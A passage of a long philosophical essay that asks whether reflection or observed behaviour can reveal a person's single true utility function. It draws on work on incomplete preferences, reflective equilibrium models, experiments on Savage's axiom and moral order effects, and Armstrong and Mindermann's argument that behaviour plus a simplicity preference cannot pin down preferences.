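| | Misery counts as much as happiness | Misery counts five times as much |
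|---|---|---|
| World X | 80 − 20 = 60 | 80 − 100 = −20 |
| World Y | 70 − 30 = 40 | 70 − 150 = −80 |
| Empty world | 0 | 0 |

X scores higher than Y in both columns, so she prefers X to Y. The empty world comes last in one column and first in the other, so she can't rank it against X or Y. gjm noted that this differs from thinking the empty world is exactly as good as X and Y, which would require each function to give all three worlds the same number.

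Derek Parfit describes a similar structure in the value of things themselves. In *Responses*, he writes that when neither of two very different things is better, they may be only "imprecisely equally good", so one could improve without becoming better than the other. He points out that "at least as good as" is transitive but "not worse than" isn't. In the table, Y is not worse than the empty world and the empty world is not worse than X, yet Y is worse than X. Parfit also distinguishes imprecise answers from questions that have no answer.

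A person's set of utility functions can shrink as she reflects. Suppose the woman starts with every weight between 1 and 5, then becomes convinced that misery counts between 3 and 3.5 times as much as happiness. World X now scores between 10 and 20, and world Y between −35 and −20. She can therefore rank X first, the empty world second and Y last, although she still has no single utility function. She needs a more precise weight only for questions whose answers depend on where it falls within the remaining range.

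Gaps in people's preferences might also make some of the preference reversals between bets less irrational than they look. *Constructive Decision Theory* reports that Kfir Eliaz and Ok argued that rational choice with incomplete preferences is consistent with such reversals. But gaps alone don't explain why people nearly always reverse in the same direction, choosing the safe bet but pricing the long shot higher.

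### Choosing when the functions conflict

The woman may still have to choose between X, Y and the empty world. One rule permits any option unless some other option is better according to every function. It rules out Y and lets her choose either X or the empty world. The rule requires no judgement that she hasn't already made, but it doesn't help her decide between those two. It also lets her swap X for the empty world and then the empty world for Y, unless she remembers that she turned down X.

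A reader of *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* proposed a more cautious rule, which scales the functions so that they roughly agree about familiar cases and then chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. If every function gives ordinary life a score of 10, and ordinary life remains available, this rule will never choose an outcome that any function scores below 10. This makes the rule attractive to anyone worried about extreme futures.

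However, the answer depends on the scale. In the table, one more happy person adds 1 in both columns, so the functions agree on this case. The lowest scores are −20 for X, −80 for Y and 0 for the empty world, so the rule selects the empty world. Suppose we instead give the worst option in each column 0 and the best 1. X then scores 1 and 0.75, Y scores 0.67 and 0, and the empty world scores 0 and 1, so the rule selects X. The functions have no natural zero or unit that would determine the right scale, and making them agree on a familiar case can't determine it either if there are several such cases to choose from.

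She could also treat the conflict as ordinary uncertainty and give each function a probability. With 50 per cent on each, X has an expected score of 20, the empty world 0 and Y −20, so she should choose X. With 20 per cent on the first function, X's score falls to −4 and she should choose the empty world. The 50 per cent scores are the same as those of a single function in which misery counts three times as much as happiness. This rule gives her a utility function, but one that depends on the probabilities she picked.

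Whether those probabilities measure anything depends on why she is unsure. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, discusses someone who may have promised at a party to vote for Mary and now thinks Fred has better policies. If he has forgotten what he told her, he can estimate the chance that he promised. But suppose he remembers every word, and he was so drunk and his words so ambiguous that it was a borderline case of promising. Then no further evidence about the party could settle whether he promised. Some philosophers think that even borderline cases have a hidden right answer, and they can treat this one as uncertainty. Others need a rule made for indeterminacy, and Williams finds no consensus on what it should be. He also mentions that the problem could be avoided by building into morality a rule that the ban on breaking promises automatically gives way in borderline cases.

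Williams uses ordinary examples. In one, you have a bag of goods to give either to a charity for the homeless or to one for the arts, and you may know exactly how much good each would do with it. Williams follows Broome in thinking that there is still no fact about how much extra art among poor children is worth as much as sparing one person a night on the street. If he is right, indeterminacy also arises in ordinary choices, although it may be more common in extreme hypotheticals.

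### Refining values before weighing them

People in this position can sometimes avoid weighing their values by describing their options in more detail. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives the example of an arborist and a baker who find a rare wild orange. At first they see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. Then they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so they can divide the orange in a way that gives them both what they want.

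London and Mohseni prove that, under certain conditions, a person should expect to gain from refining her values in this way before she acts. The proof for one person goes as follows:

1. Take the option she currently rates highest, such as volunteering at a hospital. It covers two more specific options that she hasn't yet compared, whose utilities after reflection will be u₁ and u₂. Let q be the probability that she would end up with the first of these if she simply volunteered.
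2. Assume that her present utility for volunteering equals the expected value of qu₁ + (1 − q)u₂. She therefore doesn't expect reflection to make volunteering as a whole look better or worse.
3. Assume there is some chance that u₁ and u₂ differ.
4. After reflection she can choose the better of the two. The larger of two different numbers is always greater than a weighted average of them, as long as both have some weight.
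5. So the expected utility of her best option after reflection is higher than the utility of her best option now.

Suppose volunteering has a utility of 5 and q is 1/2. She thinks reflection is equally likely to show that the specific options are worth 7 and 3 or that both are worth 5. If she reflects first, her expected utility is ½ × 7 + ½ × 5 = 6. This assumes that reflecting doesn't itself reduce her utility. If each round reduces it by a fixed amount and brings less benefit than the last, she should stop when the next round would take away more than she expects to gain.

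London and Mohseni extend this to values that a person can't or won't weigh against each other. A doctor with a dying patient may think that she has to choose between an honest answer and a kind one. But an honest answer might be a list of survival rates, or it might start with a question about what the patient wants to know. If the second answer is both the most honest and the kindest option, she doesn't need to decide how to trade honesty against kindness. According to the theorem, reflection has some chance of revealing such an option, provided that the person's expectations already allow for one. That condition is mild, but the conclusion adds little to it, and the theorem gives no reason to think that the chance is high.

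The second step of the proof excludes some of the most troubling kinds of reflection. An altruist who expects a novel to turn him into an egoist also expects to care less about giving afterwards, so the theorem doesn't imply that he should read it. London and Mohseni say they are modelling a more precise understanding of a person's existing commitments, not a transformation of her preferences.

Refinement also helps less in extreme hypotheticals, which are designed to exclude any third option. Someone choosing between two of Parfit's populations can't look for a better way to bring one about. And although London and Mohseni recommend treating one's utility function as a provisional hypothesis, their model starts from an ideal agent who has considered every possible refinement and has a fully specified utility function. An ordinary person in the model has part of that function and fills in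 more of it as she reflects. The theorem therefore gives her a reason to reflect if such a function exists, but it isn't evidence that one does.

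## Does careful reflection lead to one answer?

A person can gain from reflecting even if reflecting differently would have given her different values. But if reflection uncovers a true utility function, she should reach the same values however she reflects, just as two surveyors who measure a mountain correctly get the same height. So we need to know whether the different ways she could reflect lead to the same values and, if they don't, whether anything makes one set of values hers rather than the others.

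### What full information leaves open

Most idealising views give a person's ideal self full information. This works well when the problem is a false belief, as with the man whose puppy is really a robot. But suppose a woman must choose between looking after her sick father and working in a hospital abroad, where she would save many strangers. She learns how much her father would miss her, how many patients she would save and how she would remember either choice in twenty years. She may still be torn, because missing facts were not what made the choice hard.

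Philosophers who follow David Hume think that no one can work out from facts alone what to want for its own sake. If they are right, knowing every fact won't settle a conflict between two things that the woman values for their own sake. Under idealising subjectivism, one of them matters more only because the woman's ideal self favours it, so a subjectivist can't reply that the ideal self would see which one matters more.

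The order in which she learns things may also have a lasting effect. Even someone who will eventually read every book has to read one first, and that book may change what she looks for in the others. Many possible people resemble her and know everything, and they may want very different things, so imagining such a person instead of following the learning process may not give one answer either.

It is also unclear what full information includes. Suppose everyone who spends a month in Nozick's experience machine comes out convinced that nothing in life is better. Suppose also that the machine affects the brain in the same way as love or good food, only more strongly. A woman who now cares more about friendship than pleasure can predict that she would change her mind too. If her ideal self has spent the month in the machine, her true values are a hedonist's. If not, her ideal self doesn't know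 what the machine is like. Afterwards she would consider the change a discovery, even if she now considers it an addiction.

One possible test for harmful influences is whether they would have worked whatever their message. If an orator could persuade someone of anything, his success is no sign that he is right. But most people love the town where they grew up and would have loved another town just as much if they had grown up there, and few of them think this discredits their love. The test would also miss some harmful influences that can persuade people of only one thing.

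A fully informed version of a person might be too strange for that person to trust. No human brain could hold all the facts, so the informed version would need a far larger mind and would probably think in concepts that we lack. Suppose a man would like to fill a galaxy with happy animals, but his informed self tells him it would be best to fill it with a certain pattern of light, for reasons he can't understand. The informed self may understand something wonderful, or it may have changed too much to speak for him. The fact that it developed from him doesn't settle which, since hardly anyone would decide what is good for an ant by asking what the ant would want after becoming a genius.

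### Letting the person choose how to reflect

If the facts don't determine a single way for a person to reflect, her own attitudes might. She may trust herself more when she is calm, or wish she were kinder, and we could define her ideal self by those attitudes. Yudkowsky's definition of humanity's volition partly takes this approach.

A person may be as divided about how to reflect as about what to value. Her preferred method may depend on what she read last week, and if we ask which of her moods she trusts most, that answer may vary too. Similarly, a club that disagrees about voting rules can't settle the matter by a vote unless its members first agree how to count the votes.

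The proposal also gives her views about reflection authority over everything else she cares about. Suppose one man wants a colleague to fail and wishes he didn't want that. Another feels compassion for beggars and wishes he didn't, because he thinks compassion is weak. Most of us would side with the first man's wish. If we also side with the second man's compassion, we are relying on our own opinion of malice and kindness, not on a rule that people's desires about their desires should win.

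This proposal also implies that nobody can be mistaken about how to reflect. If a member of a sect sincerely believes that he should never read its critics, then on this view his true values are whatever he concludes without reading them. A natural objection is that he would favour a different method if he knew more, which suggests using his idealised attitudes instead of his actual ones.

We cannot choose a way to idealise a person by asking which way his idealised self would choose, because we would first need to know the right way to idealise him. Requiring only that a person approve of a method after going through it would allow far too many methods. For example, someone brainwashed into caring only about stamps would approve of the brainwashing, because without it he would have neglected stamps.

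Adding more safeguards doesn't solve the problem. Ten copies of a woman could discuss her values for a thousand years and take no step until ten more copies had approved it, but a hundred copies with a million years might still find a mistake that the smaller group missed. In ordinary life, we stop checking when it is no longer worth the trouble. But if the result of the process defines what is valuable for her, there has to be a reason it stops where it does.

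Idealising subjectivists have two replies. They can hope that all the sensible methods of reflection converge, so that a person doesn't have to choose between them. This would solve most of the problems at once, but nobody has shown that it is true. Or they can accept some vagueness. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, yet some men are clearly bald. Similarly, a woman's possible ideal selves may disagree about art and solitude, but if none of them would want to spend her life eating bricks or torturing cats, she would be making a mistake if she did either.

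The reply from vagueness keeps much of what people want from ideal selves, but it gives up the single utility function. If each ideal self has a utility function, ranking options only where the selves agree leaves some options unranked, as in the theorem about preferences with gaps.

It is still reasonable for a person with few settled convictions to defer to reflection. The argument is that we gain by following careful methods if they converge, and lose nothing if they don't, because no answer was right. But a woman who has spent her life relieving suffering might lose that commitment to a result that depended on the order of her reading. She could choose a cautious method that fills the gaps in her values and leaves her firmest convictions alone, so her present values would help decide where she ends up.

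### An adviser who has lived every life

In the mid-1990s, two philosophers questioned whether one person could have all the relevant knowledge. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that an adviser who compares different lives has to know what each is like from the inside. One of his examples is an Amish man who has never known any other way of living. An adviser who remembers laboratories and nightclubs can't experience the man's life as he does, because those memories would change the experience.

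If she lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones, so the order matters again. If she forgets each life before the next begins, she avoids this problem, but she then has to recover all the memories at once and still be able to compare them. Nothing guarantees that a mind in that condition would judge well, or that it would reach the same verdict regardless of how the memories returned. Sobel also worried that she might regard an ordinary human life as we would regard life after severe brain damage, and so advise us that we would be better off dead.

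Connie Rosati added in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that people take in experiences through their own characters. A shy person and a bold one learn different things from the same party. An adviser with no character couldn't appreciate anything, but any character would prevent her from appreciating some lives as the people who live them do. We could give her a new character for each life, but she would still need a character when she compared the lives, and the result might depend on which one she had. Rosati also asked why people should accept the authority of an adviser so unlike themselves.

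A defender can say that the adviser needs only the information relevant to the choice at hand. But for questions about what kind of life to lead, or what kind of world would be best, that information includes what whole lives are like.

### Why Smith gave up his argument for convergence

Michael Smith's theory depends on convergence more than most do, because he holds that nothing is desirable unless all ideal reasoners would want it. In 1994 he expected people's moral beliefs to converge as religious thinking declined and critical thinking improved. He also held that a coherent person who changes her mind about what is desirable will change her desires to match. On his view, ideal reasoners would end up with the same beliefs and desires.

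Smith now calls this attempt a failure, and credits the objection to Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, based on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises and rejects them for reasons he finds satisfactory. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who thinks roughly that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Both have reached reflective equilibrium, and the question is whether either is an ideal reasoner.

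Smith can't say that the ideal reasoner is the one whose premises lead him to the truth about what is desirable, because in his theory that truth depends on what ideal reasoners agree about. In 1994 he said that people who go wrong are guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He now accepts that he couldn't identify those faults without assuming what ideal reasoners would conclude.

His new argument avoids starting from moral judgements. It goes roughly as follows:

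1. An agent is a being that acts on its desires and its beliefs about how to satisfy them. Agents can be better or worse examples of their kind, as parasites can.
2. An ideal agent does what he has most reason to do, and does so robustly, meaning that he would still do it if things were somewhat different.
3. His success is fragile if his own later desires, or other people's, might lead someone to interfere with it.
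4. It is more robust if ideal agents want everyone to be able to learn and to satisfy their desires, and want not to interfere with anyone who is doing so without interfering with others.
5. So an agent who lacks these two desires is open to criticism, however coherent his other desires are.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't give anyone a complete utility function. Ideal agents would share the two desires, but they would still have to balance them against each other and against their other desires. Smith requires the shared desires only to be "suitably strong", so two agents could both meet this standard and still disagree about how much interference is acceptable to help someone.

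A critic can also reject the standard itself. An excellent parasite, for example, has no obvious reason to remain one. David Enoch raised a similar objection to related theories in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). He asked why someone should care about being an agent rather than a "shmagent", a being that is much like an agent but isn't subject to the same standards.

### Coherent but absurd conclusions

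Goodman's roulette player dropped the inference that black was due because it conflicted with a rule he accepted. In 1980 Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out that other gamblers might accept a different rule, on which a long run of red makes black more likely. That rule fits their judgements, so if equilibrium is enough for justification, they are justified in committing the gambler's fallacy.

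In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Kelly and McGrath imagine someone whose considered judgements include the claim that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. He could follow the method without error and still believe this at the end. Kelly and McGrath argue that if people may start from whatever they confidently believe, the method can lead to conclusions like his. If they may start only from judgements they are already justified in holding, then much of the justification comes from those judgements rather than from the balancing.

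In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) give the fullest recent defence of the method. They think critics expect too much of it, because a person can be justified in believing something that others know to be false, and no method leads to sensible views from every starting point. Some starting points may never lead to an equilibrium.

They also think critics underestimate how much the method can change people's judgements. In wide equilibrium the gamblers' rule needs support from background theories, and probability theory contradicts it. People also want principles that are simple, precise and cover many cases, which can lead them to revise judgements that already fit together. Revision has some limits, because otherwise anyone could pick a theory and adjust every judgement to it. For example, someone who ends up denying that promises have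 any force has probably stopped talking about promises.

Beisbart and Brun add that some judgements in the final state must be credible independently of how well they fit with the others. They leave it to theories of perception, memory and intuition to explain which ones. This requirement helps with the gamblers, who can watch what happens after long runs of red. It is harder to apply to the man who believes in random killing, because he and his critics may disagree about which moral judgements are credible. If a person's values depend on the outcome of reflection, as idealising subjectivists hold, she also can't test her starting judgements beforehand against an independent truth about what is valuable.

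Beisbart and Brun allow that careful people may reach different equilibria. They may start from different judgements, use different background theories, or weigh simplicity and precision differently. Even people who agree on all of these may resolve conflicts among their own views in a different order, and nobody has time to try every order. Rival positions may also tie. For example, physicists have rival accounts of quantum measurement, such as Bohmian mechanics and the GRW theory, and each is better than the other by some standards.

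Some considerations point towards agreement. If I learn that another careful person has reached a different equilibrium, I have a reason to look at her judgements and perhaps revise mine. Folke Tersman has argued that when people's views are coherent enough, it is almost impossible for one person to be justified in believing something and another in denying it. But Beisbart and Brun don't rely on these arguments, and recommend that we stop expecting a unique result.

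That is a good defence of reflective equilibrium as an account of justification, because two physicists can both have good grounds for their rival theories even though at most one theory is true. But it doesn't help someone who thinks the endpoint of reflection determines a person's values. If a woman could reach either of two equilibria, and nothing outside them makes one correct, she has no single true utility function.

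### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a formal model, which makes it easier to see why endpoints differ. An agent starts with some commitments and looks for a theory to account for them. She then revises her commitments and her theory in turn, each time choosing a change that raises the following score:

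Z = aA + sS + fF

A measures how well the theory accounts for her current commitments. S measures how systematic the theory is, and F measures how faithful her commitments remain to the ones she started with. The weights a, s and f reflect how important each aim is.

Suppose a woman has judgements about five rescue cases. The simple principle of saving as many people as possible fits three of them, but not her judgements about the footbridge and about killing a patient for his organs. A complicated set of principles fits all five. The scores in this example are invented, and the model uses its own formulas to calculate scores.

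| Position | A | S | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple principle, two judgements revised | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Complicated principles, nothing revised | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Simple principle, nothing revised | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The best position depends on the weights:

| Position | a = 0.4, s = 0.4, f = 0.2 | a = 0.4, s = 0.1, f = 0.5 | a = 0.1, s = 0.4, f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple principle, two judgements revised | **0.92** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
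| Complicated principles, nothing revised | 0.76 | **0.94** | 0.76 |
| Simple principle, nothing revised | 0.84 | 0.84 | **0.96** |

If she cares more about having a systematic theory that fits, she accepts the utilitarian answer about the footbridge. If she cares more about staying faithful to her original judgements, she keeps all five and either accepts complicated principles or tolerates a principle that doesn't fit. She could reflect on which weights to use, but she would then need a way to weigh the reasons for and against each choice.

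The order of revision can matter even when the weights stay the same. Let a = 0.4, s = 0.25 and f = 0.35, and suppose she starts with the simple principle and her five original judgements, which together score 0.84. If she considers her principles first, she switches to the complicated ones and scores 0.85. She stops there because going back to the simple principle would lower her score to 0.84, and revising the two judgements to suit a principle she no longer holds would lower it to 0.55. If she considers her judgements first, she revises both and scores 0.86, which she can't reach from the complicated principles without first lowering her score.

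The process always reaches a point where no further change helps, according to DebateLab@KIT's *computational philosophy projects*, an overview from Gregor Betz's research group. This follows if the agent has a limited number of possible positions and every change has to raise her score, because she can never return to a position she has left. The process can stop without reaching a full equilibrium, though. The woman who keeps the simple principle and all five judgements has stopped, but her theory still conflicts with two of her commitments.

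Real people have no such guarantee. One contributor to the online discussion *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”* suggests that a person may have several equilibria, depending on the order in which she considers arguments, or none, if her conclusions keep changing as she revisits old arguments. This can't happen in the model because the weights never change, but a real person may come to care more about simplicity after a year of studying mathematics and less after a year of nursing.

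Researchers have also used models to study agreement between people. In Freivogel's computer simulations, reported in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023), agreement increased, but the results were not unique. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023), Baumgaertner and Lassiter built a model in which every agent is certain to reach an equilibrium. They found that a community still had surprising difficulty settling on a small number of equilibria, despite many constraints on how the agents deliberated.

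These findings are compatible. If a hundred people start with a hundred different views and end with thirty, they agree more but are still far from one answer. The results also bear on a single person if we treat each order in which she might reflect as a separate agent. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is a pluralist account of justification, meaning that it can justify more than one position. But simulated agents follow a programmer's rules, so only experiments with people can show whether human reflection works the same way.

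### What people do when they reflect

Savage changed his answers to Allais's problem after considering his own axiom. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave the problem to 29 students, 17 of whom broke the axiom. Those 17 then read an argument for the axiom in the spirit of Savage, and the others read an argument against it in the spirit of Allais. When the students chose again, most kept their original answers, and the number who broke the axiom did not fall.

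This counts against the idea that people need only see the argument to recognise their mistake. But the students read a short text and may not have understood it fully, so it doesn't show that they would never recognise it. Slovic and Tversky ended their article with an imaginary debate on this point between a supporter of Allais and a supporter of Savage. The supporter of Savage can always ask for the argument to be explained further, but at some point explanation becomes pressure, as it may have when Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviewer argued with students about their bets.

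Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck found much better evidence for Savage's side in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They first asked people, with money at stake, which general rules they wanted their choices to follow. The rules included transitivity and independence, and people selected such rules about 85 per cent of the time. The participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had selected, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let them change their choices, drop the rule or leave both unchanged. People changed their choices to fit the rule in roughly half of these conflicts, and dropped the rule much less often.

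This experiment supports the view that reflection corrects mistakes more strongly than any other experiment on reflection, because people chose the rules themselves before breaking them and no one argued with them about which answer was right. But people who are shown a conflict may feel they ought to do something about it. And, as in Savage's case, a rule such as independence doesn't determine which of two conflicting choices should change.

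The two experiments also presented the choices and the rules in opposite orders. Slovic and Tversky's students made their choices before they read about the axiom, so they could judge it by those choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants first approved the rules in general terms, so they could judge their choices by the rules. The experiments differed in other ways too, but people may tend to stick with whichever they commit to first. If so, the order of the tasks affected results that seem to show whether people accept the axiom.

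In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman presented pairs of moral cases, including versions of the trolley problem, in different orders to more than 300 professional philosophers and to comparison groups without philosophical training. The order influenced the philosophers' judgements roughly as much as the comparison groups'. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is a particular problem for reflective equilibrium, because a principle can't easily correct a judgement if both have shifted for the same irrelevant reason.

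Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to reduce the effect. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case and different ways of describing it. They also included a problem like Kahneman and Tversky's choice between public health programmes, in both wordings. Making participants stop and think did not reduce the effects of order or wording. These effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion about it beforehand.

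An idealising subjectivist has in mind much more reflection than a pause in the middle of a questionnaire. Many of the philosophers would presumably have given the same answer in either order, since the effect is a difference between groups. But these results make it risky to extend Nielsen and Rehbeck's findings from lotteries to moral dilemmas. Their participants could check a few choices against a precise rule they had just approved. Someone wondering whether to push a man off a footbridge, or whether a vast population of barely happy people would be a good thing, usually has no such rule, and may adopt one because of the case she considered first. If she later learns about the order effect, she will know that the order may have influenced her, but not which order would have led her to see what she values.

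## Can values be told apart from mistakes?

Someone who learns that the order of some moral cases influenced her answers may want to know which answer came from her values and which was a mistake. The heuristics view requires some way to tell, because calling an intuition a misfire assumes that the person's values favour a different answer. Researchers who want computers to infer people's goals from their behaviour have the same problem, and two of them have stated it mathematically.

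### Four explanations of one man's behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to what the person wants. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning, biases and lapses. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the person's policy (what they would do in every situation), then p(R) = π. An observer who knows π wants to work out p and R.

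Suppose Tom takes an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it's dry, except that he also leaves it at home on rainy Mondays. His friends think he wants to stay dry without carrying things for no reason, and that he forgets the umbrella on Mondays because he is in a hurry. But three odder explanations also fit:

- Tom is fully rational. Whatever he does has a reward of 1, the alternative has 0, and he always picks the higher number. He leaves the umbrella behind on rainy Mondays because that is when he wants to get wet.
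- Tom is indifferent. Every action has a reward of 0, and his planner would make him behave in the same way whatever the rewards were.
- Tom is perfectly anti-rational. Whatever he does has a reward of −1, the alternative has 0, and he always picks the lower number. He hates everything he does.

Each pair of numbers below gives the reward for taking the umbrella and then the reward for leaving it.

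| Situation | What Tom does | Fully rational | Indifferent | Anti-rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | Leaves it | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Rainy Monday | Leaves it | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Any other rainy day | Takes it | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |

All three explanations predict exactly what Tom does every day, and so does his friends' explanation. His behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. Since the indifferent planner ignores rewards, we could combine it with a reward function on which Tom cares only about becoming pope, and it would still predict what he does.

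This matters to anyone who wants to help Tom get what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues about a helper who knows nothing about the reward function. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function for which the outcome falls short of the best by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Why simplicity doesn't single out the right explanation

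When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The online essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could refute this theory without also refuting general relativity, but we ignore the angels because they add nothing. One might hope to dismiss the anti-rational Tom in the same way.

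Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue as follows:

1. Any explanation that fits Tom is enough to reproduce his policy, because we only have to apply the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into any of the three odd explanations. For the fully rational Tom, the lines are "give 1 to the action in the policy and 0 to any other" and "choose the highest number".
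3. So all three odd explanations are about as short as an explanation can be.
4. We can also take any explanation, reverse all the rewards and have the planner treat them as if they had the opposite sign. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer.

By the last step, his friends' explanation is about as simple as the explanation that Tom longs to get soaked but carries an umbrella on most rainy days because he reasons badly.

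The argument depends partly on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the friends' explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in a few lines. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three odd explanations, but it would allow others that divide the complexity differently.

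They also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a real person is longer than the odd ones. "He forgets on Mondays" is short, but a full account of someone's biases would have to say, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is biased. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't identify the right explanation, because the sensible one would be roughly tied with its reversal.

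One conference reviewer of an earlier draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) complained that it contained no experiments with people. Another thought the result about helpers was hardly new and the main contribution was to show that simplicity doesn't help. The second reviewer seems right, because few people would have expected behaviour alone to reveal someone's values, but it was reasonable to hope that behaviour combined with a preference for simpler explanations would.

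### Why more observation doesn't help

An observer can also be unsure of someone's goals because they have seen too few of that person's choices. If a woman always takes tea when the alternative is coffee, she may love tea or merely dislike coffee. We can find out more by offering her a choice between tea and water. Offering Tom more choices wouldn't help, because the argument assumes that the observer already knows what he would do in every possible situation.

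Some uncertainty remains even about people who make no mistakes. Suppose we add 10 to a woman's rewards whenever she enters a café and subtract 10 whenever she leaves. If she always leaves eventually and doesn't mind when rewards arrive, her total for the day is the same as before, so she has no reason to behave differently. In general, an observer can't distinguish a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s from

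r(s, a) + βE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where Φ gives any bonus we like to each state, s′ is the next state, E is the expected value and β is the weight of rewards one step later. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, in the usual model of a skilled agent in a known environment, this is the only uncertainty left. We could reduce it by watching the same woman in a town with different streets, but moving Tom to another town wouldn't tell us whether he was rational.

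Researchers therefore add assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that economists and computer scientists add different ones because they have different goals. A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, so that the chance of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. They make plenty of mistakes, but big mistakes are rarer than small ones. Suppose Tom leaves his umbrella at home by mistake on nine rainy Mondays out of ten. Under this assumption, leaving it is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to him than taking it, so his regular mistake is counted as a preference.

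*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the model can fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. A poor fit will therefore rarely reveal that people don't choose in the way the model assumes. If they don't, the model still produces a definite reward function, which may not be theirs.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning how to get what they want. If we assume only that a learner's average losses from mistakes eventually shrink towards zero, we can find out which action she prefers in each situation, but we can't learn anything general about how she ranks the others. Assuming noisy rationality gives much stronger results. But to fit that assumption perfectly, a person would have to know the exact value of every action, and people who are still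 learning don't.

### A value or a misfiring rule?

A woman would throw a switch to save five people from a trolley, but wouldn't push a man off a footbridge to save them. One explanation is that she objects to killing someone with her own hands and acts on that objection. Another is that she cares only about how many people die, but mistakenly applies a rule against pushing people. Both explanations predict her choices in the two cases.

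A third explanation is that her mistake is throwing the switch. She may think killing an innocent person is always wrong, but the victim is so far away that she doesn't feel she is killing anyone. This explanation fits her behaviour just as well as the others, though people who want to correct her refusal to push rarely consider it.

Asking her doesn't settle whether her refusal reflects a value or a mistake. If she defends it, she may be stating a value or inventing an excuse for a reflex. If she later regrets it, she may have recognized a mistake, or the regret may itself be a mistake, caused by seeing the families of the five on the news but not the man she spared.

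A reader's comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a man who drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. Perhaps he doesn't really want coffee and drinks it only because he can't wake up without it. Or perhaps he really wants heroin, as he would if he tried it, and his mistake is to avoid it. Someone who wanted to help him would do very different things depending on which explanation they accepted.

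The woman on the footbridge may still have values, and there may still be a fact about which explanation of her behaviour is right, but we can't learn that fact from her behaviour and a preference for simple explanations alone. The fully rational explanation always provides a function that summarises her choices. A defender of true utility functions can't claim that this is her true utility function, because it includes all her errors, which a true utility function is supposed to leave out.

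### Looking inside the head

Armstrong and Mindermann consider whether we could learn more by examining how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only a pair of tens could beat her hand, but Bob is playing so confidently that he might have them. Alice may call because she wants his money and thinks, judging by the cards, that she will probably win, or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and thinks, judging by his confidence, that she will probably lose.

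Suppose we can read the program that Alice follows. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above 50 per cent. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls if the chance is below 50 per cent. Both programs lead to the same action, but the first clearly belongs to someone who wants money and the second to someone who wants to lose.

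However, this is clear only because we assume the parts of the program mean what their labels suggest, and a brain has no labels. Someone who finds a signal that rises when the woman thinks about pushing the man still has to decide whether it represents one of her values or interferes with them. Greene faced the same problem when he used his experiments to argue against refusing to push. To learn about values from the brain, we need a theory of what makes a brain state a desire, and the brain scans don't provide one.

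### Interpreting people charitably

Philosophers were working on such a theory, called radical interpretation, in the 1970s. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains how its two main versions differ. Donald Davidson wanted to work out a person's beliefs and desires, and the meanings of their words, from their behaviour. In a 1974 reply, David Lewis asked how we could work out the same things if we knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl. Those facts include what happens inside Karl's head, so we could use Lewis's version to tell the two Alices apart.

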